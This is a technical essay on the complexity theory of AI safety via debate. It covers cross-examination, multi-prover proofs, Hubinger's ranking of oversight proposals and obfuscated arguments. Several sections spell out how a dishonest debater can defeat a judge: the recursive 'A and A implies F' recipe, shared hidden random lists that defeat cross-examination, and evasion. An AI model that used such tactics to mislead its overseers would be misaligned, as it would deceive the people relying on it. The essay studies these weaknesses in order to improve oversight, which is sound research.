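Suppose first that, for every time k and position i, Alice's copies give the same answer more than half the time when Bob asks for bit i of the state at time k. These majority answers define a complete state S_k for every k, and Bob can play as if Alice had committed to all of these states. In each round, he challenges a half of the disputed computation in which the S states do not follow from one another, until only a single step remains, from time j to time j + 1. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

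Alice now has to state those bits openly. If they match S_j and S_(j+1), the judge can see that the machine would not have taken that step. If they don't match, at least one bit differs from the answer her copies usually give. Bob then asks copies of Alice from the start of the game for that bit. Each has a better than even chance of giving the usual answer, so the probability that at least one of ten copies contradicts Alice is more than 99.9%.

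If the copies are inconsistent, Bob can also exhibit two of their answers side by side. Suppose they say "1" 70% of the time and "0" the rest of the time. The probability that ten copies all say "1" is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, and the probability that they all say "0" is negligible. Bob therefore gets both answers with a probability of about 97%. Other degrees of inconsistency give:

| How often a copy says "1" | Both answers within 10 questions | Both answers within 100 questions |
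|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |

Copies that agree 99% of the time are hard to catch in a contradiction, but their usual answer is reliable enough that Bob can treat it as a commitment.

Barnes and colleagues call the argument "hand-wavy" when it is applied beyond Turing machines. They thought a debater would most likely get around it by evasion, never saying anything specific enough to be refuted or contradicted. An evasive debater still has to make specific claims to advance its case, and Bob can quote its earlier refusal to commit to them. They hoped this would be enough but did not rule out a dishonest strategy that mixes evasion with inconsistency. In a formal game, the judge can prevent evasion by giving Bob the win whenever a copy replies with anything but a 0 or a 1.

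### A route through 2^100 towns

Cross-examination also lets the judge test a proof far too long to write down. Take the earlier example of a road map that only a short program describes, here with 2^100 towns. Alice claims that some route visits every town exactly once. The debate can go like this:

1. Bob names two positions on the route, such as the 5th and the 6th.
2. The judge asks one copy of Alice which town is at the first position and another copy which town is at the second. Neither copy knows what the judge asked the other.
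3. Bob wins if both copies name the same town, or if the positions are consecutive and no road joins the towns. Otherwise Alice wins.

If there is such a route, Alice's copies can all answer from it, and Bob has no winning pair of positions. There may be many routes, so the copies need a rule for choosing the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order. They can follow the rule without communicating because they share a strategy.

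Suppose there is no such route, and each copy's answer depends only on the position it is asked about. The answers then form a list of 2^100 towns. If no town were repeated, the list would include every town, and if roads also joined all consecutive towns, it would be a route. So the list must contain a repeated town or a missing road, and Bob names the two positions where it occurs. The judge handles two positions and two towns, about 400 bits in all, and runs the map program once.

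The copies must be isolated from each other. If the same Alice heard both questions, she could name any two towns with a road between them, whichever positions Bob chose, and never lose.

### The proof for every problem in NEXP

Barnes and colleagues link to a separate proof that debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP. The proof here is a reconstruction using the standard table of a computation, and its details may differ from theirs.

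Each NEXP problem has an algorithm that checks proofs in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial. We call this algorithm the checker and can record its run in a table. Each row lists the checker's memory at one moment, one symbol per cell, and the next row lists the memory one step later. A mark on one cell in each row shows where the checker is reading and what stage of its program it has reached. Row 0 contains the question, followed by the proof.

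The checker reads one cell at a time and moves at most one cell per step. A cell's contents after a step therefore depend on only three cells in the previous row: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. We can also have the checker write its verdict in the first cell when it finishes and change nothing afterwards.

Alice claims that the answer is "yes", and the debate goes as follows:

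1. Bob names one cell of the table.
2. The judge asks a copy of Alice for the contents of that cell. If it is not in row 0, the judge asks three other copies for the three cells above it. Each copy receives the question under debate and the address of its own cell, and nothing else.
3. Bob wins if the cell does not follow from the three above it, if it is in row 0 and conflicts with the question or the checker's starting position, or if it is the verdict cell in the last row and does not contain "accept". Otherwise Alice wins.

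If the answer is "yes", Alice's copies pick the first valid proof in alphabetical order and answer from the table of the checker's run on that proof. No cell in that table breaks a rule, so Alice wins whatever Bob names.

If the answer is "no", at least one cell in any set of answers Alice gives breaks a rule, and Bob wins by naming it. If no cell broke a rule, row 0 would contain the question and some string in the place of the proof, each later row would follow correctly from the one before it, and the last row would contain "accept". The checker would therefore have accepted that string as a proof, which is impossible when the answer is "no".

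The same argument can be followed in a very small table. This checker reads from left to right, rejects if it meets a 0, and accepts if it reaches the blank at the end. The memory starts as 1, 0, 1, so it should reject. Square brackets mark the cell it is reading:

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1] | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | [1] | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | [1] | blank |
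| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | [blank] |

Alice's table ends in acceptance, but cell 2 changes from 0 to 1 between steps 0 and 1 while the checker is reading cell 1. Bob names cell 2 at step 1, and the judge sees that its value doesn't follow from the cells above. If Alice had known which cells the judge was comparing, she would have answered 0 here and 1 when asked about later steps.

For a checker that runs for 2^100 steps, the table has about 2^200 cells. Each address takes about 200 bits, and the judge sends four addresses and receives four symbols. The judge's work is polynomial for every problem in NEXP, because the addresses are about 2p(n) bits long and the rule for a single step is fixed.

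Bob makes the judge's task much easier by pointing to the single faulty cell. Complexity theorists had earlier shown that a judge can decide any problem in NEXP with two cooperating provers who cannot communicate. In that setting, nobody tells the judge where to look, so the proof has to make errors visible almost everywhere.

### Random answers and hidden choices

The proof so far assumes that a copy always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice might break this assumption by having each copy answer at random. The judge can prevent this by letting Bob name a cell for a consistency test, in which 500 copies must give the same answer.

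When Alice's claim is false and every cell has an answer that the copies give at least 99% of the time, these usual answers form a table in which some cell breaks a rule. Bob names that cell, and all four copies give their usual answers with probability at least 0.99^4, or about 96%. If some cell has no such answer, Bob names it for the test, and the probability that all 500 copies agree is below 1%. Alice can therefore defend a false claim at most about 4% of the time. The honest Alice never fails the test because her copies all answer from the same table.

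This repair works when each copy makes its own random choices. It doesn't help if Alice makes one random choice before the copying and hides it from Bob. Suppose that on the map of 2^100 towns, town 7 has no roads, and a road joins every pair of the remaining towns. No route can include town 7, so Alice leaves it out and repeats another town. She puts the towns in a random order and chooses at random which town to repeat, and all her copies know the list. Their answers are consistent with each other, but Bob has to find the two positions that hold the same town. If he questioned a million copies, his chance of finding both would be less than 10^−48.

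The theorem therefore requires Bob to know how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. Bob knows Alice's answer to a question if she usually gives the same one, and otherwise he knows how often she gives each answer.

Two copies of the same model would not automatically have this much information about each other, because each might use its computation on its own side of the argument. Having both debaters read from the same internal computation would come closer to meeting the assumption.

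### When the class is exactly NEXP

The result is usually stated as a lower bound, that debate with cross-examination can answer any question in NEXP. This leaves open whether such debates can also decide problems outside NEXP.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks several proposals for training AI systems by the complexity class they reach under optimal play. Hubinger warns that his proofs give only lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its rank suggests.

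Six days later, his *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, whose title refers to an idealised form of amplification, raised amplification and two related methods from PSPACE to EXP. The updated list keeps open debate at PSPACE and puts debate with cross-examination at NEXP, the highest class shown for any proposal that does not use pointers to text of unlimited length.

Under the conditions of the reconstructed proof, NEXP is also an upper bound. Suppose the judge questions only Alice's copies, their answers are fixed, and Bob knows them. Alice's strategy is then a table with at most exponentially many entries, one for each question a copy could receive. Given this table as the proof of a "yes" answer, an exponential-time checker can try everything Bob could do and confirm that he never wins, so every problem these debates decide is in NEXP. Adding an open exchange of polynomial length doesn't change the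 bound, because the checker has time to work through every possible transcript. Independent random answers don't change it either, as long as the winner under optimal play wins clearly more than half the time, since the table can list rounded probabilities instead of answers.

If the judge questions Bob's copies instead of Alice's, the debate decides the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. Nobody knows whether these are the same as the problems in NEXP. Open debate has no such asymmetry, because swapping "yes" and "no" turns any PSPACE problem into another PSPACE problem.

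If the judge can question both debaters, debate can decide at least every problem in both of these classes, since the judge can ignore one side's copies. A crude upper limit is double exponential time, 2^(2^p(n)) steps for some polynomial p, which is enough to compare every possible table for Alice with every possible table for Bob. The exact class may depend on what each debater knows about the other's answers. For example, suppose the judge asks a copy of each debater for one bit, and Alice wins if the bits match. If the answers are fixed, whichever debater knows the other's bit wins. If neither knows, neither can do better than answering at random, and each wins with probability 1/2. Barnes and colleagues claim no upper bound for their full set of rules, which allows both sides to cross-examine.

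### What the gain over PSPACE depends on

Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If the two classes were equal, an open debate could settle every problem covered here, though perhaps with a different judge and a much longer transcript. Cross-examination would then make some debates more convenient to run, but it would not increase the set of problems that debate can decide. The ambiguity that Barnes and colleagues observed would still complicate the halving debate, which requires whole states.

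In a comment on Hubinger's post, a reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. Nobody could then build the optimal players these theorems describe, so the theorems would be irrelevant to the safety of systems people can build. The reader noted that this argument assumes P does not contain PSPACE. For cross-examination, the corresponding assumption is that P does not contain NEXP, and this is a theorem, because P is known to differ from EXP and NEXP contains EXP. If two polynomial-time debaters could play every cross-examination debate optimally, running them with the judge would decide any NEXP problem in polynomial time, so no such debaters exist.

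Another reader replied that trained models will not be optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. That seems right as a defence of the theorem, but it does not support the safety claim. In a table with 2^200 cells, a Bob who is slightly worse than optimal may fail to find the faulty cell, and Alice then wins with a false claim. Barnes and colleagues had already noted that they were mostly assuming that debaters could handle exponentially large objects and find the flaws in them.

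### A game that may have no equilibrium

A second concern in the writeup is that the game may have no equilibrium. A debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, but its own copies have to predict it perfectly to stay consistent. Since the opponent may also be a copy, the debater cannot be both unpredictable to its opponent and predictable to its copies.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of one another, teammates lose if they play different moves, and no team can coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team learns to play paper. If teammates each choose uniformly at random, they disagree two times out of three, and an opposing team that agrees on one fixed move will win more often than it loses. Each team can gain an advantage over any strategy the other uses, so no pair of strategies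 is stable.

Finite two-player games normally have an equilibrium because a player can choose a complete plan at random and keep it secret. A team whose members could both see one secret die roll would have a stable strategy here. Separate copies can do this only if they share a secret. In the town 7 example, sharing a hidden random list gives Alice a stable way to defend a false claim, and Bob almost never catches her.

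Without shared secrets, the same example behaves like the rock-paper-scissors game, because each player wants to adapt to the other. If Bob knows Alice's list, he names the repeated town and wins. If Alice knows which positions Bob is likely to name, she puts the repeated town in two positions he almost never names. The NEXP theorem avoids this problem by letting Bob respond to Alice's strategy, and a training process would have to reproduce that order for the theorem to apply.

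True claims are stable in the proof. When the answer is "yes", Alice's copies can all answer honestly from one correct table, so it does not matter whether Bob can predict them. The cycles arise when Alice has to defend a false claim. Training would involve many such debates, at least early on, and Barnes and colleagues expected that the conflicting incentives might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

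They said they believed there were no equilibria, but did not prove this for their full rules. In its Alignment Project research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute lists cross-examination among the alternative debate protocols and asks under what conditions such methods have desirable equilibria.

### A different device with the same name

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the name cross-examination for the faulty-gate debate, which needs no isolated copies because the transcript records Alice's commitment. Some proofs for polynomial-time debaters likewise have the honest debater write out a whole argument. A table of 2^200 cells is too large to write down, so the judge instead asks isolated copies about single cells, and each copy answers without knowing which other cells the judge will check.

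## What private messages and limited memory add to a contest of two provers

In a cross-examined debate, copies of Alice answer questions without knowing what the other copies heard or what Bob said later. Complexity theorists studied such restrictions long before anyone applied them to AI. They assumed unbounded provers and a polynomial-time judge, and asked how the class of problems the judge can decide changes with the number of provers, the messages each prover sees and how much each one remembers.

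### One prover and random questions

Suppose Alice makes a false claim about a program that runs for 2^100 steps, and there is no Bob to challenge it. If the judge tosses a coin at each split to decide which half to examine, Alice can always keep one half true, so the judge has only a 2^−100 chance of picking the false half all 100 times.

Random questions are much more likely to catch a lying prover if a lie in one place forces lies almost everywhere. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan achieved this by turning logical formulas into polynomials. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) describes a version of this method, in which "x and y" becomes x·y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but the judge can also substitute other numbers.

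For example, one of the four settings of x and y makes "x and y" true, so x·y adds up to 1 over the four settings. Alice claims that the total is 2:

1. The judge asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x. Alice needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so she answers 2x.
2. The judge picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. Alice is now committed to a sum of 14, when the true sum is 7.
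3. The judge sets x to 7 and asks for the polynomial in y. The true answer is 7y. Alice needs values that add up to 14, so she answers 14y.
4. The judge picks 3 for y. Alice's polynomial gives 42, but 7 × 3 is 21, so the judge rejects her claim.

Alice avoids being caught only if the judge picks a number where her polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% over two rounds. With m variables and a polynomial of degree at most d in each, the chance is at most dm/K if the judge picks from K numbers. Checking a formula with 100 variables takes only 100 rounds, even though the variables have 2^100 possible settings.

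Shamir extended the method from counting to every problem in PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers one prover can prove to a coin-tossing judge, so IP contains all of PSPACE. IP can't be larger than PSPACE, because the memory-saving search for open debates also works here if the program averages over the judge's coin tosses, so IP = PSPACE.

*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the changes to open debate that leave the class at PSPACE, including a Bob who plays randomly and a judge who reads only a few bits. The class also stays at PSPACE whether the winning probabilities for true and false claims are far apart or almost equal. Restrictions on what the players see or remember have a larger effect.

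### Two provers who cannot communicate

Unlike a proof written in advance, a single prover can adapt each answer to earlier questions. Babai and colleagues say this difference explains the apparent jump from PSPACE to NEXP.

A judge can get the effect of a written proof from two provers who cooperate but cannot communicate. The judge asks prover 1 a list of, say, 1,000 questions, then asks prover 2 one of them at random. Prover 2 hears only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the others. Its answers to all possible questions form a fixed table, which may be exponentially long.

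If prover 1's answers all match the table, the judge has in effect looked up 1,000 entries in a fixed proof. The judge chooses the questions so that any fixed proof of a false claim almost certainly fails. If prover 1 changes even one answer to suit the other questions, the judge has a 1/1,000 chance of repeating that question to prover 2 and seeing the mismatch. If prover 1 does this in each of 10,000 repetitions, its chance of never being caught is only about 0.005%. The provers may confer between repetitions but not during one.

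Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers can convince a judge of every "yes" answer in NEXP. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown that adding more provers cannot extend this beyond NEXP, because a nondeterministic exponential-time machine can guess all the provers' answers and try every sequence of coin tosses. The class of problems that isolated provers can prove to a polynomial-time judge is called MIP, so the two results together show that MIP = NEXP.

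Since P differs from NEXP, these were the first efficiently checkable proofs for problems that provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. But the judge tosses coins, and Babai and colleagues noted that nobody had ruled out randomised polynomial-time algorithms for all of NEXP.

### What an opponent saves the judge

Isolation keeps the provers from changing a false proof, but the judge still has to find the flaw. If only one cell is faulty in a computation table with 2^200 cells, a judge checking cells at random without Bob's help would need about 2^200 attempts to find it.

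Babai and colleagues spread the errors out by extending the table to the values of a polynomial at many more points. The provers could answer from any table, so the judge first tests at random whether their answers are close to a polynomial of low degree. Designing this test was one of the main technical steps of the proof. The judge then questions one prover as in the x·y example, but gets the final value from the table instead of calculating it from a formula.

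The test cannot exclude a few wrong entries. But if the answers differ from a low-degree polynomial at fewer than a quarter of the points, and the judge picks from a large enough set of numbers, no other low-degree polynomial is that close to the answers. The judge can then reach a conclusion about that polynomial despite the wrong entries.

So with Bob, the judge doesn't need the special format, the coin tosses or most of the questions. But the verdict then depends on Bob finding one cell among 2^200, while the random test works without an opponent.

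The version with an opponent also predates AI debate. Babai and colleagues credit Simon and Orponen with a game in which an opponent attacks a fixed table of answers, and Peterson and Reif with one in which two isolated players face an opponent who talks to both. Both games characterise NEXP, so the NEXP result for cross-examination is close to a known theorem, as was the PSPACE result for open debate.

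### Competing provers who speak privately to the judge

*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines refereed games before turning to quantum versions. In a refereed game, Alice and Bob argue for opposite answers, unlike the isolated provers in MIP, who argue for the same one. Neither sees the other's messages to the judge, but each remembers everything they have seen.

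Hidden messages can make it optimal to play at random, as when Bob must guess a bit he can't see. Complexity theorists therefore use the probability of winning to define what such games decide. In the exact model, Alice can win with probability at least 1/2 when the answer is "yes", and Bob can hold her below 1/2 when it is "no". In the approximate model, whoever defends the right answer can win with probability at least 2/3.

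Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that in the approximate model these games decide PSPACE when the judge questions each prover once, in parallel, and EXP when there are polynomially many rounds. The EXP upper bound comes from earlier work by Koller and Megiddo. The game has exponentially many positions, and finding the best random strategies means solving a system of linear inequalities of roughly that size, which takes exponential time. Gutoski and Watrous noted that little was known about the cases in between, such as a constant number of rounds.

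The judge must also keep its coin tosses secret. If both provers see them, the class falls back to PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games.

### Players who forget

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games whose players have imperfect information or imperfect recall. A player with imperfect information does not see all the moves. A player with imperfect recall forgets some of what it did or saw, and may have to act with little or no memory of earlier rounds.

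If only Alice has imperfect recall, the games decide exactly NEXP. If only Bob has imperfect recall, they decide coNEXP, the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. Feigenbaum reports that both results hold in the exact and approximate models. When both players have imperfect recall, the known characterisation was not quite tight.

Limiting Alice's memory enlarges the class of problems the judge can decide, because a forgetful Alice is easier to catch cheating. If she forgets each question before she hears the next, she can't adapt her answers to one another, and each round is like a conversation with a separate isolated prover.

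A cross-examined debater has imperfect recall because no copy of Alice remembers what the other copies heard. Kilian and Rubinfeld similarly show, in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, that a single prover can cheat no more easily than several isolated provers if the protocol erases all but a fixed polynomial amount of the prover's memory between rounds.

The result of Feigenbaum and colleagues is more general than the proof for cross-examined debate, which does not cover copies of Alice that share a secret random list. Their games allow such secrets because each player can choose a complete plan at random before the game and follow it throughout. A shared secret defeats a judge who relies on Bob to name the flaw in a false proof. The games still decide all of NEXP, because the judge can ignore Bob and use the random test, which is very likely to catch a false proof whichever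 one Alice chose.

Shared secrets don't take the class beyond NEXP either. Writing down the probability of each of Alice's possible plans might take doubly exponential space. But in the approximate model, a random sample of exponentially many plans does almost as well against any strategy of Bob's. An exponential-time checker can read the sample, compute Bob's best strategy against it and confirm that Alice still wins often enough.

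### Ranking oversight proposals by class

Hubinger's 2020 ranking applies such classes to methods of training AI systems. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, a polynomial-time person has a strategy for giving feedback that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The person can also put questions to the model. The corrected list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* is:

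| Proposal | Class |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | P |
| Open debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification and market making with pointers to text of any length | R |

R contains every problem that some algorithm can solve, however long it takes. Recursive reward modelling trains models to help people evaluate other models.

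The EXP proof for amplification works like the computation table, except that row 0 contains no unknown proof. To answer a question about a machine at step i, the person asks the model about step i − 1 and works out step i from the answer. The starting state is known, so an optimal model's answers are correct at every later step.

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training a predictor to forecast what a person will eventually think about a question. An adversary keeps showing the person arguments and earns a reward for moving the forecast. Once the forecast stops changing, it should match what the person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments.

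A reader objected that market making corresponds only to NP, because the person has to check the arguments unaided. If the person can add only two numbers at a time, a debate can settle the sum of N numbers in about log N statements, while market making needs about N. Hubinger replied that the adversary can cite the predictor's totals for the two halves of the list, which the person then adds. If the predictor is right about shorter lists, one argument is enough.

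The person then has to trust predictions they can't check. During training, some will be wrong, and feedback based on them will reward wrong answers. Errors can also support each other, as in the reader's example of a predictor that justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by "2 + 5 = 8", and the other way round. Hubinger thought the person could, at least in theory, accept only arguments that lead to smaller cases, but the reader doubted that most questions have obvious smaller cases.

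Another reader argued that debate would also reach R if one could assume correct answers to all smaller questions. Hubinger disagreed, saying that correctness on smaller cases was a step in his induction, not an extra assumption, and that the same induction failed for debate because the person can judge only trees of polynomial length. The reader's concern about training is harder to dismiss. If each step in a chain of 1,000 is independently right 99% of the time, the chain is right only about 0.004% of the time.

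The training may not settle on correct answers. Suppose a person estimates how many of N coins show heads by counting the revealed heads and adding half the number of unrevealed coins. If the predictor gives the true total from the start, the adversary gets no reward. If the adversary reveals one random coin at a time and the predictor adapts, each coin moves the forecast by about half a head, and the adversary is rewarded for the change. Hubinger replied that the adversary should be myopic, optimizing only for the current step and ignoring how its strategy affects the predictor. The reader doubted that training would produce this behaviour.

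*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) presents market making as a possible alternative to debate for groups of language models. It suggests that agents without access to past information couldn't scheme over long periods.

These objections show why a higher class does not make a proposal safer. Pointers move market making from EXP to R, but the person still has to trust the predictor on questions they can't check. Hubinger distinguishes an answer that is correct at the optimum from one that the person can verify. Proposals in the same class can also differ. For instance, one prover and a coin-tossing judge can decide the same problems as open debate, but the proof relies on polynomials and does not carry over to a judge who consults a black box.

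A reader of the ranking also pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small case of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The same reader found the original debate proof more informative than Hubinger's proofs because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also how debate should encourage honesty in practice, while Hubinger's simulate Turing machines. Hubinger replied that his proofs are best read as analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory.

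### The models side by side

The players in every row are unbounded, and the judge runs in polynomial time.

| Model | Who competes | What is hidden or forgotten | Class decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Alice and Bob | Nothing | PSPACE |
| One prover (IP) | No one; the judge tosses coins | The judge's future coin tosses | PSPACE |
| Isolated provers (MIP) | No one; the provers cooperate | Each other's questions and answers | NEXP |
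| Refereed game, one parallel round | Alice and Bob | Each other's messages | PSPACE |
| Refereed game, polynomially many rounds | Alice and Bob | Each other's messages | EXP |
| Imperfect recall for Alice only | Alice and Bob | Alice forgets earlier rounds | NEXP |
| Imperfect recall for Bob only | Alice and Bob | Bob forgets earlier rounds | coNEXP |
| Cross-examination of Alice, with Bob knowing her answers | Alice and Bob | Her copies don't see the later debate or each other's questions | NEXP |

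## False arguments that bounded debaters cannot refute

Both proofs depend on Bob finding the false part of a false argument, either a false half of a computation or a faulty cell in Alice's table. The proofs guarantee that the false part exists, but Bob can find it only because they assume he has unlimited computing time. A bounded debater, limited to a feasible amount of computation, may know that Alice's conclusion is false but not where her argument goes wrong, in which case he has to guess.

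Bob will almost never find the flaw in a long argument by guessing. Suppose an argument has 2^20 steps, about a million, and exactly one is wrong. If Bob picks half of the remaining steps at random twenty times, he reaches the wrong step only if all twenty choices are right, which happens about once in a million debates. He would need about three million debates for a 95% chance of finding the flaw, which is more work than checking every step once.

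### A string that exists but nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about whether any binary string passes a test Q. Both debaters have an argument that such a string must exist, but neither knows which string passes. For example, a program that turns every 300-bit string into a 256-bit string must give the same output for two inputs, because there are more inputs than outputs. Cryptographers design such programs so that nobody can feasibly find such a pair.

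Alice claims that no n-bit string passes Q. She splits her claim into two cases: no string beginning with 0 passes, and no string beginning with 1 passes. Bob knows that at least one case is false, but not which, so he picks one at random. Alice then splits that case by the second bit, and so on. After n choices a single string is left, and the judge tests it.

If exactly one string passes Q, Bob reaches it with probability 2^−n. For n = 100, that is about 1 in 10^30. If k strings pass, his chance is k times as large, which is still negligible unless a sizeable share of all strings pass. An unbounded Bob would try every string before making his first choice, so he would always win.

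### A composite number with no known factor

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) uses the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that it is composite without revealing a factor, but finding the factors seems far harder.

Alice claims that a product of two primes is itself prime. To defend this, she only has to rule out factors up to the product's square root, since the smaller prime must lie in that range. She splits the range at a number X and claims that neither part contains a factor. She chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be in either part.

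One of the two claims is false. If Bob could always tell which one in polynomial time, he would have a fast factoring algorithm. Each answer would halve the range the factor might lie in, so about 1,000 answers would identify it.

Alice can also divide the range into many intervals at once and claim that none contains a factor. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses this version to show how much work the problem can add. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that the debaters can follow, and spelling out each one for a person takes another 1,000 steps. If Bob can name the false step, Alice spells out only that one, and the debate covers 2,000 steps instead of a million. Otherwise, he has to check all million steps, so the debate saves no work.

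Bob's own argument consists of the result of the primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate, just as Bob says about her argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this lie to succeed. Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without giving her own argument the same credit. Barnes also noted in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the proof isn't very long. The lie is more dangerous when the honest argument is also long and hard to search.

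### Errors spread over a long count

In Barnes and colleagues' third case, the debaters can count the items in a short range exactly. For longer ranges they have only a heuristic, whose estimates are right on average but usually a little off. They also know the exact total for one very long range.

Suppose that total is 1,000 and Alice claims 1,008. She has to state a count for each half:

| | First half | Second half | Total |
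|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Heuristic estimate | 497 | 501 | 998 |
| Alice's claim | 502 | 506 | 1,008 |

Neither debater knows the true counts for the halves. Alice's claimed total is 10 more than the sum of the two estimates, so she adds 5 to each. Bob has the same heuristic. Both of her counts look 5 too high to him, so he has no reason to prefer one half to the other.

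The same thing happens at each later split. On average, Alice's claim is 4 too high for half the range, 2 too high for a quarter and 1 too high for an eighth. For shorter ranges, the average excess is less than one item. If the heuristic is accurate enough on short ranges, most of her claims about them are exactly right. When Bob reaches a range short enough to count, he will probably find that Alice's count is correct.

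Each random choice discards half of the remaining argument and, on average, half of its errors. Eight errors become four, then two, then one, so after log₂(8) = 3 choices Bob can expect only one error to be left. Each further choice is as likely to discard that error as to keep it. If the debate has many more splits than log₂ of the number of errors, Bob will probably end at a correct step. In an argument with 2^20 steps, his chances are:

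| Wrong steps | Random choices until one is left on average | Chance that the last step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 in 131,072 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 19 | 1 in 2 |

Bob's guesses help only when a substantial share of the steps are wrong, and Alice can keep that share small without knowing where her errors are.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The argument has only a few wrong steps and is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

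Irving and others raised the general problem that a bounded debater may be unable to refute a false argument. Several years later, Barnes and Christiano added evidence from debates between people, finding that a dishonest debater could often make such an argument in ordinary language.

Their post also gives a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. She then argues for F in two parts:

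1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

The argument's two parts, "A" and "A implies F", would together prove F, which is false, so at least one part must be false. If A is true, the second part is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first part is false, but the second is true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one part is false, and it is equally likely to be either one.

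Alice defends each part in the same way. For the first, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" itself implies A. For the second, she picks a statement C and claims that C implies "A implies F", and that this whole implication implies "A implies F". Exactly one of the four claims is false:

| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
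| false | B is false | "B implies A" implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies "A implies F" |
| true | C is false | "C implies (A implies F)" implies "A implies F" |

Every split is logically valid, so Bob can't attack the structure of the argument. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million claims, only one of which is false, and Alice doesn't need to know which one.

The version for ordinary language is less exact. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it would help her case if it is false. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. Eventually, she is either defending something true or can assume so many false claims that her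 conclusion follows easily.

More recent work still treats the problem as a central weakness of debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says researchers are actively looking for ways to avoid it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires a debate to give nearly the same results as working through the whole argument, and names obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail. Working through the whole of an obfuscated argument would expose the error, but the argument is too long for anyone to do so.

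### Why the judge cannot just distrust long arguments

If the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't find a flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. Rejecting any argument too long to check would restore soundness but sacrifice completeness, because many true answers may also need long arguments. Under that rule, a liar could defeat a long, correct argument by claiming it must contain an error somewhere.

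An honest argument and an obfuscated one look almost identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is very probably free of errors, and the other says that it probably contains at least one. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random will find no error 99.9% of the time.

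Barnes told Filan that liars who could force a draw worried her as much as liars who could win, because a method that usually ends in a draw is unusable.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might identify obfuscated arguments. One candidate is a mismatch between the argument and the debater's actual reasons for its belief, but honest debaters may also have to argue differently from how they think. An expert may reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts that a judge has no reason to trust, and then have to give a longer argument that doesn't rely on them.

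Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so these traits don't distinguish them from false ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics, they had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of the argument, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was whether to be roughly 100% or 96% confident in it. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

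A reader suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. A physicist who has solved many problems might distrust an argument because they feel that its approach will get messy and another would be cleaner. That feeling may be a good reason for suspicion, but it is hard to prove to a layperson, and the second debate could become obfuscated too.

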